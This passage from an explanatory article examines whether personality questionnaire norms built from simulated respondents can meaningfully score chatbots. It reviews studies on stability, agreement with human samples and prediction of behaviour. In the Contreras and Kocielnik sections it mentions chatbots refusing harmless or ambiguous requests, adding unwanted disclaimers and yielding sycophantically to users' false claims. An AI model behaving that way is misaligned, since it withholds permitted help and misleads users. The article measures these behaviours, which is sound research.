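It is usually simpler to run all the simulated respondents again, and a researcher could do this soon after a model's release. Rewording the persona prompt can also require a new norm. After Zhou and colleagues changed the wording, patterns estimated from the new prompts predicted answers better than rescaled patterns from the old prompts in all six model pairs they tested.

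A model can also change while its name stays the same. The name "gpt-4o", which Vera Pichardo used to request ratings, refers to whatever version OpenAI currently assigns to it. A published norm should therefore specify the exact model version and the date of testing.

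## What would show that a simulated norm works?

A simulated norm works if it passes three tests. First, a chatbot's T-score should stay roughly the same when the researcher builds the norm in another reasonable way. Second, the norm's percentiles should match those of an independent sample. Third, the scores should help predict how chatbots behave. No published study appears to have applied all three tests to a simulated norm, but related experiments suggest that many simulated norms would fail at least one.

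### Stability under other reasonable choices

A researcher who builds a simulated norm has to choose a model, a temperature, the wording of the instructions and much else, often without a clear right answer. If these choices change the norm a lot, a T-score reflects the researcher's decisions as much as the chatbot.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. These people had answered a six-item scale on whether people get what they deserve, and a two-item scale comparing gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. The simulations varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model received the items all at once, one scale at a time or one by one.

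Cummins compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.05 of the range of the first scale. The simulated samples differed from the human sample by 0.19 on average, with the middle 95% between 0.04 and 0.36. The scale runs from 6 to 36, so the difference was 1.5 points for the human halves and an average of 5.7 points for the simulated samples. The gap was smaller on the gut-feelings scale, where the simulated samples differed from the human sample by 0.07 and the human halves differed by 0.03.

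The best simulations were therefore about as close as a second human sample, but a researcher without human data could not have identified them. The choices that suited one scale did not reliably suit the other, and the errors on the two scales correlated at only 0.12 across the simulations.

The correlation between the two scales was even less stable. It was 0.26 among people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated samples. In one GPT-3.5 set-up, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed it from 0.24 to −0.18. A correlation from a sample of 85 people is also imprecise. Cummins found that the correlations in two random halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.24, about the same as the typical error of the simulated samples, 0.26. This makes it hard to say how inaccurate the simulations were. But sampling error can't explain why the simulations differed so much from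 one another, because they all simulated the same 85 people.

Cummins also repeated Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 study of associations between survey answers. The original simulated pattern of associations correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 new set-ups, and among the 53 that gave enough usable answers, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Changing a prompt without altering its meaning can also change the answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using five personas. They varied the persona description, the instruction, the item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), with five equivalent versions of each. Combining these gave 625 prompts with the same meaning for each persona and item. The answer distributions for two such prompts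 differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

In most of the models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item. For each item, Schwager and colleagues then calculated

artifact share = W / (W + P)

where W is the variation explained by the four kinds of rewording and P is the variation explained by which of the five personas was answering. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, this share was above 50% for some items. These are small models, and five personas whose descriptions reveal little about their traits will produce a small P. A norm made with a stronger model and more varied personas should do better.

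A norm needs stable T-scores, but neither study measured their stability. A format change that shifts the chatbot's and the personas' raw answers equally would leave the T-score unchanged, so researchers should compare T-scores rather than raw answers across versions of the prompt.

The chatbot's own answers also vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected over two million answers, mainly from 25 open models. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. In models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item still had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale, even at temperature 0.

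Averaging over items reduces this variation. If the variation is independent across items, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item becomes 0.1 for the mean of a nine-item scale. That is 1.4 T-score points if the norm's standard deviation is 0.70, and 2.9 if variance compression has reduced it to 0.35.

Tosato and colleagues also rewrote the items to suit AI systems, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were no more stable, so the items' human-oriented wording doesn't fully explain the instability. Having the models reason before answering generally made their answers less consistent.

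A researcher can test a norm's stability by first listing the reasonable ways to build it, then calculating the T-scores of a few chatbots under each and publishing the full range. Cummins recommends this kind of plan, preferably registered before the researcher sees any results.

The range should also inform the margin of error. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, argue that a confidence interval for a normed score should include the uncertainty from sampling the norm group. If scores follow a normal curve, this part of a T-score's standard error is about

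10 × √((1 + z²/2) / n)

With 200 respondents, the standard error is 0.7 points at a T-score of 50 and 1.2 points at 70. With 10,000 simulated respondents, it is less than 0.2 points at 70. But if T-scores vary across reasonable versions of the norm with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total error is still about 5 points, and adding respondents doesn't reduce it. Similarly, adding personas to a single-model norm doesn't remove differences between models.

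### Agreement with an independent sample

A norm can be stable and still be wrong, so researchers also need to compare it with a sample from its target population. If that population is human, the sample must consist of people whose answers were not used to build or adjust the norm.

Comparing means and standard deviations is not enough. As *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* explains, test makers usually work out what share of the sample falls at or below each raw score, then convert these percentiles to norm scores using the normal curve. An error in a percentile therefore becomes an error in the norm score. A researcher can check the percentiles directly:

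1. Find the raw scores at the simulated norm's 2nd, 16th, 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles, which correspond to T-scores of about 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70.
2. Calculate the percentage of the independent sample at or below each of these raw scores.
3. Compare the differences with what chance would produce. For a percentile p, written as a proportion, and n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n).

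The table shows an invented result for 1,000 people and a much larger simulated sample. The last column is about two standard errors.

| Percentile in the simulated norm | People at or below that score | Difference expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 9% | up to 0.9 points |
| 16th | 18% | up to 2.3 points |
| 50th | 51% | up to 3.1 points |
| 84th | 85% | up to 2.3 points |
| 98th | 98% | up to 0.9 points |

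The norm is accurate from the 16th percentile upwards but inaccurate at the bottom. A chatbot with a T-score of 30 on the simulated norm appears to score lower than 98% of people, but about one person in 11 scores that low, so its T-score should be 37. Missing low scorers, as in Song and Hong's study, would cause this kind of error.

An overall test of the distribution can miss such errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest difference between the cumulative percentages in two samples. With 1,000 people and a much larger simulated sample, that difference has to exceed about 4.3 percentage points to be statistically significant. A norm could therefore pass even if 5% of people scored below its 2nd percentile, more than twice as many as expected. Ahn and colleagues used this test but also checked for answers that were too concentrated, used too few of the options, or had lost one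 of two peaks.

Checking the norm at the extremes also requires a large independent sample. Among 100 people, only two should fall below the 2nd percentile, so the researcher can't reliably tell whether the true share is 2% or 4%.

If a researcher tries many set-ups and keeps the best one, the data used to choose it will make it look more accurate than it is. Cummins therefore recommends choosing the set-up on one part of the human sample and testing it on the rest. In the study of 85 people, the best set-up reproduced the correlation between the two scales to within 0.003 in one half of the sample but was off by 0.381 in the other. In the second study, which had 500 people, the best set-up's match to the human pattern of associations fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

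To be worth using, a simulated norm also has to improve on simpler methods. Kumagae and Kaneko found that a Gaussian copula, a much simpler statistical model, covered the range of human respondents better than any language model they tested.

Validating a norm for a new test is harder, because success on one scale does not guarantee success on another. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports some encouraging results for two new scales that were developed from simulated answers and then given to people, with about 300 respondents per study. Both scales reached scalar invariance, so simulated and human scores could be compared, though two groups can still have different averages on a test that is equally valid for both. The paper recommends simulated answers for early work on a scale's structure, but not as a substitute for validation at the individual level.

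For items that apply only to AI systems, the right independent sample depends on what the norm is meant to represent. If it represents chatbots, the researcher can compare it with a group of different models, although 25 models are far too few to check the 2nd percentile. If it represents fictional characters, the researcher can draw new characters from the same collection and have another model play them. Agreement would show that the norm does not depend on one model or one set of characters, but both models could still portray the characters wrongly.

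### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Even an accurate percentile is of little use if a chatbot's questionnaire answers are unrelated to its behavior. Earlier studies found weak links between the two, but they mostly used human personality tests, so the links might have been weak because the tests measured human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with a questionnaire about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers.

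The questionnaire had 300 items: 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four options each. Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, in a new conversation each time. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, which together included 100 of them. All five had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and their loadings were nearly the same in two halves of the data, with a congruence of at least 0.957.

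To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. Three AI judges rated all of the responses, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table shows the correlations between the models' average ratings from different sources.

| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Questionnaire and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
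|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

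People and AI judges broadly agreed about the models' behaviour, but the questionnaire scores predicted almost none of it. Unreliable human ratings explain little of this. The ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, yet their correlation with the questionnaire scores was slightly negative. The verbosity ratings were so unreliable that even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is fairly good by comparison, but its confidence interval was wide, from −0.18 to 0.70. The verbosity score also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

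The 25 models are a small sample, and some come from the same developer. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. More varied requests might also reveal stronger correlations. But the confidence interval for the average correlation across the five factors ran from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate overall link.

The choice of judge matters when testing a norm this way. Responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the scale predicted behaviour reasonably well.

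A norm cannot fix a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour. If researchers score every chatbot against the same norm, converting raw scores to T-scores subtracts one constant and divides by another, which leaves every correlation unchanged. Converting to percentiles keeps the chatbots in the same order. If the correlation with behaviour is 0.09, chatbots with a T-score of 70 on the questionnaire should have an average T-score of only about 52 for behaviour.

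Separate single-model norms can change how the chatbots rank, so they could strengthen or weaken the link between scores and behaviour. Researchers would have to compare how well scores with and without these norms correlate with behaviour.

The link between questionnaires and behaviour is often weak in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research by Dang, King and Inzlicht in which questionnaires and behavioural tasks for the same trait correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. But long-term studies show that the Big Five predict human outcomes such as divorce and success at work. Comparable evidence for chatbots would make the low correlations between their questionnaire scores and their behaviour on specific tasks less worrying.

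Answers to more specific questions can track behaviour more closely. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards particular tasks, then had them perform those tasks. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and checked whether its answers and behaviour changed together.

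When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between the models' answers and their behavior averaged 0.40 across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (yielding to the user's opinion). Big Five scores had almost no predictive value. Some of the 0.40 probably arose because the models could see their earlier answers. When the task was in a separate conversation, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Across all four tasks, including one on implicit bias, only two of the 11 models still showed a reliable positive link.

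Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 30 persona prompts. The models' self-descriptions generally became more consistent between conversations, but every model that had lacked a reliable link between self-description and behaviour still lacked one. This is a particular problem for simulated norms, because a model may change its answers for each persona without changing its behaviour to match. A chatbot could then rank above 90% of the personas on an honesty scale without behaving more honestly than they do.

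### Other ways to interpret a score

Human norms are stronger on the first two tests. Shao and colleagues converted nine models' scores to z-scores using the mean and standard deviation of 603,322 human respondents, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of people. With a sample this large, the sampling error is negligible, and the norm does not depend on how a simulation is set up. Most models scored higher than people on every trait except extraversion, with the largest differences on conscientiousness and emotional stability.

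Shao and colleagues do not assume that the questionnaires measure the same traits in models and people (measurement invariance), so these z-scores compare questionnaire answers and do not show that the models are more conscientious than people. Missing answers also complicate the comparison. Across all seven questionnaires, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no usable rating for 38% of items, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers averaged the remaining items, whereas every person in the norm sample answered all 50 personality items. Shao and colleagues also leave open whether the scores predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

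Human norms can also distinguish poorly between chatbots. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models had more extreme trait scores, often outside the usual human range. If the human mean for agreeableness is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 0.70, chatbots scoring 4.8 and 5.0 would have T-scores of 67 and 70. Both describe themselves as unusually agreeable by human standards, but the top of the answer scale leaves little room for differences between them.

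A many-model norm separates chatbots better, but questionnaire scores can still disagree with human ratings. Contreras standardised both sets of scores within the same group of 25 models, so a T-score of 50 is the average for that group. On guardedness, Llama 4 Maverick had a T-score of 47 on the questionnaire but 69 in the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30 on the questionnaire, while people rated it slightly above average. Because both sets of scores use the same norm sample, the disagreement comes from the questionnaire and not from a mismatch between samples.

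With 25 independent models, the standard error of the mean is 2 T-score points, and similarities between models reduce the effective sample size. Adding or removing models changes every model's score. Recalculating the norm would also hide any shift that all chatbots share, as a single-model norm would.

Response bias is also a greater danger here than with human norms, because Meyer and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the variation between models. They also showed that a researcher can change a model's apparent personality by choosing different items from the same questionnaire. A many-model norm therefore needs a balance of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Contreras's verbosity scale, which has the strongest link to behaviour, has few reverse-keyed items and so has little protection against this bias.

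A fixed behavioural threshold needs no norm. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* gives the example of a reading test that a child passes by reading a text aloud within a set time and without too many errors. A developer could similarly require that a chatbot endorse a user's false claim in no more than 5% of test conversations. The developer could interpret the result without knowing how other chatbots perform.

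Such a threshold still has to pass a stability test, because different conversations may give different failure rates. It also requires enough data, because a chatbot that never endorses a false claim in 100 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The developer must also justify the 5% limit and choose conversations that resemble real use. The threshold doesn't show whether the chatbot is unusual, which is what norms are for.

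### What each test would allow

Some uses of simulated respondents do not require a valid norm. Before giving a new questionnaire to people or chatbots, a researcher can test it on them to look for confusing instructions, items that nobody endorses and items that everyone answers the same way. These findings justify inspecting an item but are not enough to justify deleting it.

Song and Hong compared simulated and human answers, including on whether each answer option was useful. Their model almost never chose the lowest option for the computer items, so a researcher relying on it might have removed an option that accounted for about a fifth of human answers. Simulated respondents are also unsuitable for estimating a questionnaire's reliability. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that they overstated internal consistency compared with human data.

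A norm that passes only the stability test could help track a single model whose weights never change. Suppose a company runs an open model of this kind and wants to know how a new system prompt affects its self-described agreeableness. It could test the model before and after the change and score both results against the original norm table. A rise from 50 to 55 would mean the score had moved by half the standard deviation of the simulated characters. The raw scores would also show the change, but the norm provides a unit for judging its size.

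A norm that also agrees with an independent sample would support statements such as "this chatbot rates itself as more agreeable than 80% of British adults", but only for the scale, population and model version tested. If norms built the same way had repeatedly passed such tests on similar scales, researchers would have some reason to use the method on a new scale before human data were available.

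Claims about how a chatbot will behave require evidence from the behavioural test. Even a correlation of 0.40, the best in Contreras's study, would explain only 16% of the differences between chatbots in how verbose people find them. A developer could use such scores to decide which chatbots to examine first, but would still have to read the chatbots' output.
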